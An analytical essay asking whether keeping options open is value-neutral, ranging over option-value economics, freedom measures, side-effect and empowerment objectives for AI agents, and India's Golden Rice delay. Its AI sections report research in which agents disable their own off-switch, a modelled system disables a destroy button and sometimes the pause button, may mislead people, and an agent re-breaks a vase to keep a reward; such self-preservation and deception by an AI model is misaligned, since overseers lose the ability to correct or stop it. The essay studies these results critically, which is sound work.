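# Whether keeping options open is a neutral goal or a value choice

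## What it means to keep options open, and what would make that neutral

Keeping options open means acting now so that a later choice remains possible. A government that spares a valley this year can still dam it next year, but if it floods the valley now, it cannot get the old one back. An option is a course of action or an outcome that a person or group can still bring about, and optionality is the state of having many options left. In the 1960s and 1970s, economists worked out how to value such options, largely in disputes over wild land. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), optionality refers more practically to whether governments, firms or whole societies could still change course after coming to depend on the technology.

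Some writers on AI go further and tie keeping options open to human control. They hold that people control AI as long as they can still reverse course, and that people can share the goal of preserving that ability whatever else they value. If control were mainly the ability to reverse course, and that ability favored no particular direction, a plan to keep humans in control would need no theory of the good society.

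### Control as the ability to turn back

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose its influence without any AI system rebelling. People now steer economies, states and cultures partly by open means, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without noticing, because these systems cannot run without human work. Wages make up around 60 per cent of the gross domestic product of the United States and consumer spending around 70 per cent, so firms have to cater to people who earn and spend. States need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and police who might refuse an order. If AI systems take over the work, a state that lives on taxes from AI firms comes to resemble the oil-rich countries that political scientists call rentier states, which can neglect their citizens because they do not need their taxes. Fixing a problem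 in one place may also do harm in another. For example, citizens who ask the state to share out the wealth that AI produces come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

At the end of this process people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Kulveit and colleagues class that condition as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers both extinction and the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They do so mainly because the condition would be permanent, as the process "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction". They count it as an enormous loss even if people live no worse than today, on dividends or state payments, while most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. People would have lost the power to direct resources towards ends they chose.

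Kulveit and colleagues do not say which ends are good. They ask how far a system satisfies what humans want, and in a footnote they set aside whether today's systems are ethical or just. This makes their argument acceptable to a wide range of people. It also means that the human influence they hope to preserve includes every kind, even the demand that sustains human trafficking, which they mention themselves.

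Other writers also treat the inability to reverse course as the mark of lost control. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) traces this inability to politics. Institutions chase whatever issue is prominent, neglect slow work, and delegate more and more to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). Meanwhile, their capacity to deliberate withers, and once nobody can contest a decision, nobody can undo the delegation. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international panel of experts, covers the possibility that an AI system operates beyond anyone's control. According to the security association ASIS International, the report treats regaining control as expensive or even impossible in that case, and it records wide disagreement among experts about how likely the scenario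 is.

"Expensive or even impossible" is a useful phrase because it makes reversibility depend on how difficult a change would be. A legal right to stop is then weak evidence that a decision can be reversed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of what national "sovereignty" over AI means, coins the term "retained option value" for "the practical scope for changing course after resources have been committed". Tran imagines two hospitals. In one, an oversight committee may suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe substitute. The other could easily switch suppliers, but no one there has a duty to consider complaints. Neither hospital can really change course, although each has an option on paper.

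Tran therefore gives more weight to a data transfer that the hospital has actually tried, a funded continuity plan and staff who still know how to do the work than to a list of alternative vendors or a termination clause. Whether an alternative is feasible depends on the decision, the acceptable level of service, the budget and the deadline. The spare staff, compatible interfaces and trial migrations that keep an alternative available also reduce efficiency in the short run. Similarly, *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a business economics model of how firms adopt AI, repeats an older warning that a series of decisions is an option only if the holder has a credible right, a limited downside and a real decision still to make.

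An option also has to belong to someone. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) advises the leaders of a possible United States government project to "maintain optionality" by staying able to abandon the race to AGI if compelling evidence shows that they cannot run it safely. This requires procedures for an emergency pause and plans for diplomacy with adversaries. The same passage treats stopping autocratic states from using AI to dominate the world as a key priority. These options belong to one government, which would use some of them to close off the options of others.

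*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives reversal a smaller role. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome is not already certain, and to achieve them reliably. Being able to change a goal matters on this account. A tourist who refuses to leave a blocked road misses the flight and loses the holiday, when a small change of route would have saved it. But control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and subordinates whose goals fit those of the whole. The paper adds that a failure to change goals need not by itself be a loss of control, since someone can keep firm control over a goal they should have dropped. Reversibility without control also counts against the strong claim. Hardly anyone would say that a government was in control if it could cancel any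 policy but carry none through.

In their account, control is also relative to who has it and at what level. In their example of a delivery company, a union widens what the drivers can do, but for the managers it is a source of misalignment with the company's goals. More options for the drivers may mean less control for the firm. Saying that "humans" keep their options therefore doesn't specify which humans.

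These points still leave a weaker claim, that anyone who cannot reverse course at all will lose control at the first serious mistake. This claim appeals even to people who disagree about ends. A socialist and a libertarian want different things from AI, but each might find that a system running the courts does damage by their own standards, and each would then want to be able to withdraw it. They need not agree beforehand on what would count as damage. John Rawls's "primary goods", such as liberties and income, have the same structure, since he supposed that people want them whatever their plan of life. The argument assumes that each person might learn something that would change their mind, and that the same open options would serve each of them. Economists have formalized the assumption about learning.

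### The Arrow-Fisher-Henry model

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, objected that studies of environmental damage treated uncertain matters as if they were certain. They asked when a planner should develop a piece of wild land if development can't be undone and the benefits of leaving the land alone will become known only later. The French economist Claude Henry published a parallel analysis in the same year. Their planner picks the course with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, and has no aversion to risk or special fondness for nature.

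For example, a dam could be built in a valley either now or later. Building now yields 2 now and 4 later, while building later yields only the 4. The untouched valley yields nothing now, and later it proves to be worth either 10 or 0, with equal chance. Building the dam destroys the valley permanently.

| Course | Now | Later, if the valley is worth 10 | Later, if the valley is worth 0 | Expected total |
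|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Preserve outright | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 0 | 10 | 4 | 7 |

A planner who forgets that information will arrive compares 6 from building with 5 from waiting, and builds. That is a mistake, because waiting has an expected value of 7. If the planner learns that the valley is worth 10, they keep it, and if they learn that it is worth 0, they build the dam and get 4. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it, 7 − 5 = 2. In general, if D is the dam's later yield and V is the valley's later worth, the quasi-option value is the expected value of the larger of D and V, minus the larger of their two expected values.

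Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the figure as a shadow tax, a notional charge that corrects a planner who forgets that information will arrive. Subtracting 2 from the value of building leaves 4 against 5 for not building, so the planner rightly waits. Fisher and Hanemann also insist that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit like timber or fishing. A planner who allows for new information from the start finds the 7 without any correction. *Metis AI* (2026), an essay on tasks that resist automation, concludes from Arrow and Fisher that standard expected-value optimisation, on which most AI design rests, leans towards irreversible action. This is mistaken, because the planner who arrives at 7 is also maximising expected value, and the error comes from deciding everything at once on average figures.

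Economists use "option value" more broadly, for the extra value of any choice that keeps later choices open when one may learn something in the meantime. Quasi-option value is the part that comes only from expected learning. The distinction matters because people sometimes change their minds after learning a new fact and sometimes because they come to want different things. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) addresses the second case by valuing natural assets on the assumption that future preferences are uncertain. It finds strong motives for conservation, which under certain conditions are equivalent to discounting future benefits at a lower rate.

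### What the result depends on

Quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, according to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis. If engineers could remove the dam at no cost and restore the valley, the planner would build at once, collect the 2, and still have the full choice later, for a total of 9. But even when all three conditions hold, waiting is not always best.

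If the dam's first yield rises from 2 to 4, building now gives 8 and waiting still gives 7, so building is better even though the quasi-option value is still 2. Building early carries an even chance of losing a valley worth 10 in return for a dam worth 4. That is an expected loss of 3, so any first yield above 3 justifies building. Fisher and Hanemann wrote partly to correct the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had confused quasi-option value, which is always positive in this model, with the net advantage of preservation, which can be negative. Arrow and Fisher had warned that an irreversible act may still be right. Its irreversibility lowers its benefits, which the planner then weighs against the costs as usual.

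The other figures also depend on what the planner values. A planner who counts only what visitors spend might value the valley at 5 in the good case. Waiting would then be worth 4.5, and the planner should build the dam. A planner who thinks the valley's animals and plants matter for their own sake might value it at 30, and then even preserving it outright would be worth 15, more than the dam. Both planners use the same formula and take learning into account, but they disagree about why the valley matters, which is the kind of question that keeping options open was meant to leave undecided.

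The result also depends on learning taking place. Waiting is worth 7 if the information arrives in time and 5 if it does not, while building now is worth 6, so waiting is better only if the probability that the information arrives in time exceeds one half. A postponement without any research programme behind it may well be worth less than building. A study that costs more than 1 is not worth commissioning, because the information raises the planner's best result only from 6 to 7. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Here option value is 2 (7 minus 5) and the value of information is 1 (7 minus 6).

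Sometimes people can learn only by going ahead with some development. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning. Their example is oil off the Californian coast, where a company finds out whether a formation holds oil by drilling a test well. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development. Fisher and Hanemann doubt that it is common in environmental disputes, because the uncertainty there is mostly about the benefits of preservation, and biologists can study a forest without cutting it down. But they think the question has to be settled by evidence in each case.

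For AI, the evidence might well support the opposite conclusion in some cases. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* compares a firm that waits, and so learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation, with one that pays a limited sum for a trial and postpones the larger commitment. Uncertainty can favour either approach. Hanemann likewise found that some of the original conclusions need revising once a planner can develop a little instead of having to develop everything or nothing.

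The hardest question is which act to class as irreversible. In the valley, building is the final step and leaving things alone keeps the choice open. Suppose instead that factories discharge waste into a lake. Letting them continue saves 2 now and 4 later but kills the lake, which, if preserved, will later prove to be worth either 10 or 0. A town that stops the discharge today can allow it again later. The figures are the same as the valley's, but here doing nothing is worth 6 and intervening at once is worth 7. A planner told only to keep options open cannot know whether to act or hold back until someone specifies what would be lost and how.

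The scenario of Kulveit and colleagues resembles the lake. Firms and states adopt AI for local advantages without anyone deciding to disempower humanity, and the failure to intervene makes the result irreversible. In other cases, both courses can do irreversible harm. Patients may die if approval of a medicine is delayed, while early approval might do lasting harm. The OECD makes a similar point about economics, noting that both the benefits a policy protects and the costs of the policy itself can be irreversible, and it mentions equipment that has only one use, such as fishing fleets. When both courses risk irreversible losses, the model still works, but the planner has to assign a value to each loss and can no longer default to whichever course looks like waiting.

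### Three senses of neutral

Political philosophers who debate whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life commonly distinguish a policy's justification from its effects. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls hoped that institutions would not be designed to favour any particular doctrine, but he gave up neutrality of effect as impracticable because any lasting constitution influences which ways of life gain followers. Claims about keeping options open need that distinction and another about measurement.

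A policy is neutral in its reasons if one can defend it without assuming any particular view of what is good. "Wait, because we may learn something" meets this test among people who are unsure of their own judgement, but not for a villager who holds the valley sacred and would refuse the dam whatever a survey found. If she supports waiting, she does so because it spares the valley for now. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes remedies that include "mandatory inefficiency" and deliberately slow decisions. It admits that these waste resources by utilitarian standards, but defends them for the sake of human agency. A utilitarian could reasonably answer that human agency is a value like any other.

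A policy is neutral in its effects only if it favours no party and no outcome over others. Suppose the sacred valley has a neighbour who is certain that it is worth nothing. By his estimate, building now yields 6 and waiting to build later yields 4. A rule of waiting gives the villager everything she wants in the first period, while the neighbour loses 2 to gain information he does not think he needs. On a larger scale, Kulveit and colleagues concede that limits on AI will often sacrifice potential value, and that if some countries give up its economic benefits, the strongest economies may belong to states whose people have the least influence. Tran notes that institutions can preserve unequal arrangements while adapting to change.

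In the remaining sense, a policy is neutral if one can say which situation contains more options without ranking them. The untouched valley seems to have two possible futures and the flooded one only one, but the dam's electricity might run a mill or a clinic, which would open choices for people who have few. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough to eat, who can decide whether to eat now or a little later and whether or not to scratch his left ear. The man can make such decisions all day, but Raz denies that he has an adequate range of choice. Researchers have proposed formal counts of people's options as goals for AI systems, and any such count has to address the fact that many trivial decisions don't add up to an adequate range of choice. The dam example avoids this difficulty only because it adds up what the options are worth instead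 of counting them, so somebody must have valued them first.

Three objections target these weak points. First, waiting permanently loses some benefits, including benefits to people who will die before the decision is made. Second, keeping options open favours the status quo and the states, firms or groups that already hold the position, stock or technology in question, because they keep it while the matter is undecided. Third, some good futures need commitment, the deliberate giving up of an option, because other people will build their plans only on a promise that its maker cannot take back.

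## AI systems designed to preserve human options

A designer who wants an AI system to keep people's options open has to measure those options with a number that the system can compare across situations. The measure would be neutral if the designer could calculate it without ranking the options. Economists and philosophers were looking for such a measure long before AI researchers needed one.

### Counting options

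In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) prove that any ranking of option sets by freedom of choice that satisfies three plausible axioms must depend only on the number of options. The first axiom is that all sets with a single option rank equally, since none of them leaves a choice. The second is that two options give more freedom than either alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets does not change their order. Suppose Ann can travel only by train and Ben only by red car, so their freedom is equal. If each also gets a blue car, their freedom must still be equal, so a train and a blue car give as much freedom as a red car and a blue car. The same argument extends to larger sets.

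Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle of counting options naive. A second colour of car adds almost no freedom for most travellers, yet under this principle a shop could increase its customers' freedom without limit by stocking one shirt in more and more shades. The obvious axiom to drop is the one that says adding the same option to two sets doesn't change how they rank, because the value of adding a blue car depends on which cars are already available. But anyone who drops it has to decide how similar two options are, and a commuter and a wedding chauffeur may disagree about whether a red car and a blue one are the same option.

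The economist David Kreps avoided the problem in 1979 by starting from the preferences of a person who picks a menu now and will choose from it later. He assumed that a larger menu is never worse, and that an option that adds nothing to a menu still adds nothing after the menu has grown. He proved that such a person behaves as if she were unsure of her future tastes and valued each menu by adding up what she would get from it under each possible taste. Suppose a commuter may come to prefer the train, which would then be worth 5 to her and a car 1, or may come to prefer driving, with a car worth 4 and the train 1. A car alone is worth 5 in total, and a car and a train together are worth 9. A red car and a blue car together are still worth only 5. The second car adds no value, but only because the commuter's possible tastes have ranked the options, much as the planner in the dam example had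 to put a value on the valley first. Ryan (2012), in lecture slides on such rankings, similarly divides the results in this field into those that match a simple rule such as counting and those that imply some further structure such as a utility function.

In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the philosopher Ian Carter defends measuring people's overall freedom. He argues that freedom has "non-specific" value: people have reason to want it apart from the value of the particular things it lets them do, partly because they don't yet know which things will prove worth doing. A measure that weighted each option by its value would miss this. Carter therefore counts possible actions by their physical extent in space and time, and considers which actions a person could combine and how likely others are to prevent them. On this measure, being able to choose a second colour of car adds almost no freedom,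 because the driver can travel the same roads in either colour.

Casting a vote, however, takes less movement than walking round a field, and most people would rather give up the walk. Carter can answer that they are judging the specific value of voting, not the amount of freedom it contains. This keeps the measure neutral but weakens the case for building an AI system around it, since a system that maximised freedom in this sense might remove people's option to vote in order to preserve their option to walk.

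### Agents that pay a price for closing options

AI researchers met the same difficulty when they tried to stop machines from doing needless damage. A reinforcement learning agent learns to maximise a numerical reward and ignores whatever the reward leaves out. An agent rewarded for crossing a room quickly will break a vase that stands in its way, and no designer can list every such object beforehand. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a general penalty for making situations harder to reach. For every possible state of the environment, the method compares how easily the agent can reach it now with how easily it could have done so from a baseline state, then averages the reductions.

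Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could still return to the baseline itself, so they penalized breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. They also failed in a small grid-based test world where the agent must push a box aside to reach its goal. Every push is strictly irreversible because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. But a box pushed into a corner can never move again, while a box pushed to the right still can. Only the averaged measure gives the agent a reason to take the slightly longer route that pushes the box to the right.

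Krakovna and colleagues use two more gridworlds to show that the choice of baseline changes what the agent does. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. An agent that compares the present with the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible. In the other, a vase will fall off the belt and break unless the agent rescues it, and the agent receives a reward for the rescue. If the agent compares the present with what would have happened had it never acted, it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step avoids both behaviours, provided that the comparison includes delayed effects.

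*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation, which looks at the goals an agent could achieve rather than the states it could reach. The method assumes that designers will find and correct mistakes in the reward, but that a correction comes too late if the agent has already wrecked the equipment. It therefore gives the agent auxiliary goals besides its main task and penalizes any change in how well the agent could pursue them, compared with doing nothing at that step. Gains are penalized as much as losses because otherwise an agent about to be switched off could hide, improving its prospects for every goal without penalty.

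Turner and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds. The agent typically earned 1 point for completing its task, and a score hidden from it deducted 2 points for a particular side effect, such as wedging a crate in a corner or bumping into a person. Five randomly chosen auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour. The version that learned by trial and error still disabled its own off-switch, because its penalty measured effects only one step ahead and the shutdown came later.

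Using random goals spares the designer from choosing them, but it does not make the measure neutral when goals conflict. Turner and colleagues take the success of so few random goals as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to pursue others. In a small grid, a crate stuck in a corner is bad for almost any purpose. Building the dam in the valley, however, helps some goals by defeating others, and a penalty on the total change does not settle which goals matter more.

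The choice of baseline is not neutral either. Turner and colleagues explain that each baseline assumes something about how well the world already suits the agent's designers. Comparing with the starting state assumes that things were in order when the agent arrived, while comparing with inaction assumes that processes already under way are heading somewhere acceptable. Under the step-by-step comparison, an agent is not penalized for doing nothing, so it could watch factories poison the lake in the earlier example even though intervening would keep the more valuable option open.

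### Helping one person at another's expense

Both penalties protect the agent's own options, while a separate line of research focuses on what people can do. It goes back to empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, which expresses in bits how much an agent's actions can influence its later situation. If every action leads to the same result, empowerment is zero. An assistant that increases its user's empowerment can in principle be useful without knowing what the user wants.

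Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to AI systems that suggest code while a programmer types. They reason that a programmer who writes predictable text has little influence on the result, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where a real decision begins. To make training examples, they cut existing programs off at random points and kept the longest continuation that a language model rated as likely enough. The assistant learns to complete only that much. The method requires no ratings from people.

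In a double-blind study, 18 programmers tried this assistant and an untrained model limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. Fourteen preferred the trained assistant for use in practice. They accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.18 per cent of the other model's, and deleted an average of about 10 characters per accepted suggestion instead of 13. The trained assistant also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person against 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. Eleven of the 18 found its suggestions more relevant, but that majority could easily be due to chance. Ellis and colleagues used only competitive programming problems, and each participant worked on one of two.

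The result is good evidence that people like an assistant that stops in time. It is weaker evidence about preserving options, because the training treats a choice as important when a language model predicts it poorly. An unusual variable name would count as important, and a standard but insecure way of storing passwords might not.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how an assistant trained to help one user affects a bystander. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walk around a five-by-five grid towards goals that reappear elsewhere once reached, and boxes block some of the paths. The assistant learns to move the boxes for the user's benefit. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability, and trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and serve it.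 They compared the bystander's empowerment over three steps with what it would have been beside an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
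| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows, where the empowerment objective does much less harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant serving an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander, whereas the empowerment assistant assumes the bystander will move around anyway when it calculates the user's prospects. Even with the empowerment objective, the bystander loses in more than a quarter of the layouts. In one of them, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner and the assistant leaves it there because the user never needs that square. This counts as a loss only because the comparison is with an assistant acting at random, which sometimes moves the box, rather than with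 one that does nothing.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both parties' empowerment. In 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had harmed the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's success. They weighted the two parties equally, and they note that there is no ground truth about whom to put first. Their simulated people follow fixed rules and never adapt to the assistant, so the percentages are not estimates for offices or hospitals.

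### Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) build their answer to the question of whom to put first into the AI system's objective. They define a goal as a set of states of the world in which a person would count it as attained. Goal-attainment capability is the probability that the person would reach the goal if she pursued it, discounted for delay. It accounts for her own mistakes and the likely behavior of other people and the AI system. The system doesn't try to find out which goal she actually has. It raises her capability for each possible goal to a power greater than 1, adds up the results, and takes the base-2 logarithm to get her individual power in bits.

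They derive this formula from axioms, the most important of which here is "neutrality". It requires that a person's power depend only on how many goals she can attain and how surely, not on which goals they are. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty therefore has log₂ k bits of power, so four goals give 2 bits. If the list includes two trivial variants of each goal, say one with a red ribbon and one with a blue, she has eight goals and 3 bits. Splitting every goal this way adds one bit, as much as doubling the number of goals that differ in ways she cares about. The man in Raz's pit does well by this measure. If he can make ten independent either-or choices about trifles, he has 1,024 possible combinations and 10 bits, while someone with a choice of 500 occupations has just under 9.

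Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in an appendix that some goals come in many more variations than others, which invites error and manipulation. They suggest treating every possible state of the system's world model as a goal, so that no one has to list goals separately. But someone must still decide which differences in the world count as different states, and Heitzig and Potham include the granularity of the world model among the things that could go wrong. Krakovna and colleagues' average over all states raises the same difficulty.

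The measure is openly not neutral between people. It combines their power by adding up 2^(−ξb) for each person, where b is her power in bits. The sum measures disempowerment, so the system tries to keep it small. The parameter ξ sets how strongly the objective penalizes inequality. With ξ = 2, a person with no bits contributes 1, a person with one bit 1/4, and a person with two bits 1/16. If four people have one bit each, the total is 1. If one of them then loses her bit, she alone contributes 1, and the other three always contribute something above zero, so no gain to them can make up for her loss. With five people, the total starts at 5/4, and one person's loss of her only bit is outweighed once each of the other four has more than two bits.

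A utilitarian would object that the protection holds even when three people could gain enormously, and someone who believes in inviolable rights would object that it gives way when four could. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. The effects are not neutral either, because people who already hold a lot of power count for little, and the score improves when power moves from the strong to the weak.

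Six parameters in the objective are, in their own word, normative.

| Parameter | Allowed values | What a larger value does |
|---|---|---|
| γ_h | between 0 and 1 | gives more weight to goals that take a long time to attain |
| ζ | above 1 | favours goals that a person can attain reliably |
| ξ | above 0 | protects the people with the least power more strongly |
| η | above 0 | evens out human power over time |
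| γ_r | between 0 and 1 | gives more weight to human power in the distant future |
| ρ | above 0 | penalises uncertainty about future human power |

A seventh parameter controls how strongly the system tries to raise the score. The design limits it because the score will almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

The 2026 paper mathematically derives the behaviour that should follow in a series of simple situations, and leaves empirical tests to a follow-up. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), refers to a learning experiment in a gridworld.

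In everyday assistance, the system limits how many options it offers, since people choose worse from very long menus. With ζ = 2, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. It is 2 for a person with β = 1 and about 19 for one with β = 3. The system also asks for confirmation before it carries out a command. If the person gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time and cares little about delay (γ_h = 0.99), asking once raises her capability from about 0.89 to 0.964. Asking twice would lower it slightly, to 0.958, because of the extra delay and the extra chances of a mistake. After confirmation the system obeys, since refusing would take the goal away from her altogether. Where it can, it also makes binding promises about its own conduct, which reduce its own options but enlarge human options, because people plan better when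 they know what it will do.

The result about switching the system off bears on control in the sense of being able to turn back. Heitzig and Potham imagine a pause button and a destroy button, both of which the system can disable. For most parameter values it disables the destroy button, because destruction would take its help away permanently. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless people are too likely to press it or depend too much on the system's help. In one simulation a person has 100 bits of power with the system and 90 without it, and there is an appreciable chance that she would destroy it if she could. The system leaves her the pause button only if the chance that she presses it at any step is below about one in eleven. For large amounts of power, the limit is roughly one divided by the number of bits that the system's help adds, so if its help added 50 bits, the limit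 would be about one in fifty.

This outcome follows from treating all goals alike. In the model, a working button is worth one bit, like any other choice between two alternatives, whereas losing the system means permanently losing ten bits. People who think the power to shut an AI system down matters more than other choices would have to give that goal extra weight, which the neutrality axiom forbids. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, the problem gets worse as people rely on AI for more of their work, because they would lose more help if the system were paused, giving it less reason to allow a pause. Heitzig and Potham propose partly remedying this by making the system assume that it may break down or become corrupted at any time, which would discourage it from making people dependent.

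They also expect that the system might sometimes mislead people about each other's behaviour, for instance when false beliefs would help them cooperate. They doubt that this is clearly undesirable, since it would happen only when it increased total human power. That defence works only for someone who already accepts their way of measuring power.

### The case for explicit value choices

Heitzig and Potham do not claim to have removed values from the design. They argue that people can adjust the trade-offs through the parameters, and they ask AI researchers to debate whether systems should follow objectives of this kind at all. The case for such objectives is that any assistant acting among several people has to weigh them against each other. Yang and colleagues' user-only assistant implicitly gave the bystander a weight of zero. Under Heitzig and Potham's design, a regulator or a patients'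 association could demand a different ξ, and everyone could see how the change would affect the person with one bit left.

The argument is persuasive for inequality, where most of the dispute is about a single number, ξ. A libertarian who rejects the redistribution can at least identify what to reject. But the argument is not neutral in its reasons, because any value of ξ has to be defended by a view of what people owe each other.

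It works less well for the list of goals, where the ribbons and the shutdown button matter. Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the system starts without knowing what people want and gradually gives more weight to the goals they seem to have. That would give trivial variants less weight, much as the tastes of Kreps's commuter do, but the system would again have to infer people's goals, which the approach was designed to avoid. For the purely goal-agnostic version, they hope to derive the list from what large language models have learned about human goals in general. The system would then not need to monitor individuals' aims, but a person who disagreed with the list would have no single number to contest.

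## Golden Rice: what two decades of waiting cost

The planner in the dam example gives up a yield of 2 by waiting, but later benefits from what was learned in the meantime. When governments postpone a food or a medicine, some of the people who lose by the delay may not live to benefit from it. That loss can be roughly measured for Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply provitamin A. Two economists have calculated how much healthy life India lost without it, and how large a harm the government must have feared for the delay to make sense.

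The human body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A. Rice plants make beta-carotene in their leaves but not in the grains people eat. Golden Rice has added genes that make the plant produce beta-carotene there too, which turns the grain yellow. Vitamin A deficiency weakens the immune system and damages the eyes, mostly in small children with poor diets. It blinds up to 500,000 children a year, half of whom die within 12 months, according to World Health Organization data cited in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*.

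### From the first plants to the courts

Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and their colleagues described the first Golden Rice plants in the journal *Science* in January 2000. The project partnered with the agrochemical company Syngenta that year, partly to prepare applications for approval, and expected commercial varieties by 2002. The early grains contained about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and later versions up to 35. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States cleared the rice as safe to eat in 2017 and 2018. But no government allowed farmers to grow it commercially until July 2021, when the Philippines issued a permit to its state rice institute, PhilRice.

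In October 2022, MASIPAG, a network of farmers, scientists and non-governmental organisations, led Greenpeace and other opponents in asking the Philippine Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. Farmers in the province of Antique were piloting the crop by February 2023. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, holding that conflicting scientific views and uncertainty about the risks created potentially grave threats to people and the environment. It barred commercial growing until the agencies submit "proof of safety and compliance with all legal requirements". The order also covered field testing, according to the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*.

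The court removed one item from its order in August 2024 but kept the ban, and PhilRice petitioned the Supreme Court to reverse it. In December 2025 the review was still pending and the ban in force, according to a United States Department of Agriculture report described in Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Four provinces or islands also banned growing genetically engineered crops, while farmers elsewhere in the country grew engineered corn on 741,000 hectares. In April 2026 regulators approved a different engineered rice, high in iron and zinc, for growing, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). At the end of September 2026, ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology, and an industry association held a workshop for judges that representatives of the Supreme Court attended.

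### Working back from the delay

India had not introduced Golden Rice, and Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) ask in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* how much harm its government must have feared to prefer waiting. They assume that the government weighed costs and benefits sensibly, and they use a real-options model, which treats approval as an investment that a government can make now or postpone.

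They first value the rice as if it carried no risks. They measure health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness, and value each at 500 dollars, which they call rather low. About 74 per cent of the benefit is irreversible, because it comes from preventing deaths, blindness and scarred corneas in children under six. The costs are small, because the developers give the technology away and the government pays only for a publicity campaign and some continued breeding.

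They then add one unknown, the perceived cost of approval, which covers whatever else held the government back, whether worry about the environment or fear of losing votes. The government does not know whether the harm is real, but it expects to find out after ten years on average, though the information may arrive at any time. It gives even odds that the fear will prove groundless. If it learns that the fear is groundless, it introduces the rice then, and otherwise it never does.

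At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a dollar received on that uncertain date is worth about 77 cents today, so waiting is worth half of 77 per cent of the rice's full value.

| Item | Value in 2002, millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Irreversible health benefits | 2,072 |
| Reversible health benefits | 712 |
| Publicity campaign | −16 |
| Continued breeding | −4 |
| Introducing the rice at once, with no feared harm | 2,764 |
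| Waiting for information | 1,067 |
| Perceived cost that makes waiting equally good | 1,697 |

The threshold is N(μ + (1 − q)h)/(μ + h), where N is the 2,764 million, μ is the discount rate, h is the yearly rate at which the information may arrive (0.1) and q is the chance that the fear is groundless (0.5). The 1.7 billion dollars is about 199 million a year when spread over ten years, and 85 times what introducing the rice would have cost. Wesseler and Zilberman treat it as a measure of the opposition's economic power.

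The 1.7 billion makes sense only as an expected loss. In the model, a government that confirms the harm abandons the crop, but if the harm were certain to cost only 1.7 billion, introducing the rice would still leave a gain of more than a billion. The figure is consistent with the model if the harm would cost about 3.4 billion and has an even chance of being real. On that reading, the government must have feared a loss greater than the rice's total possible benefits.

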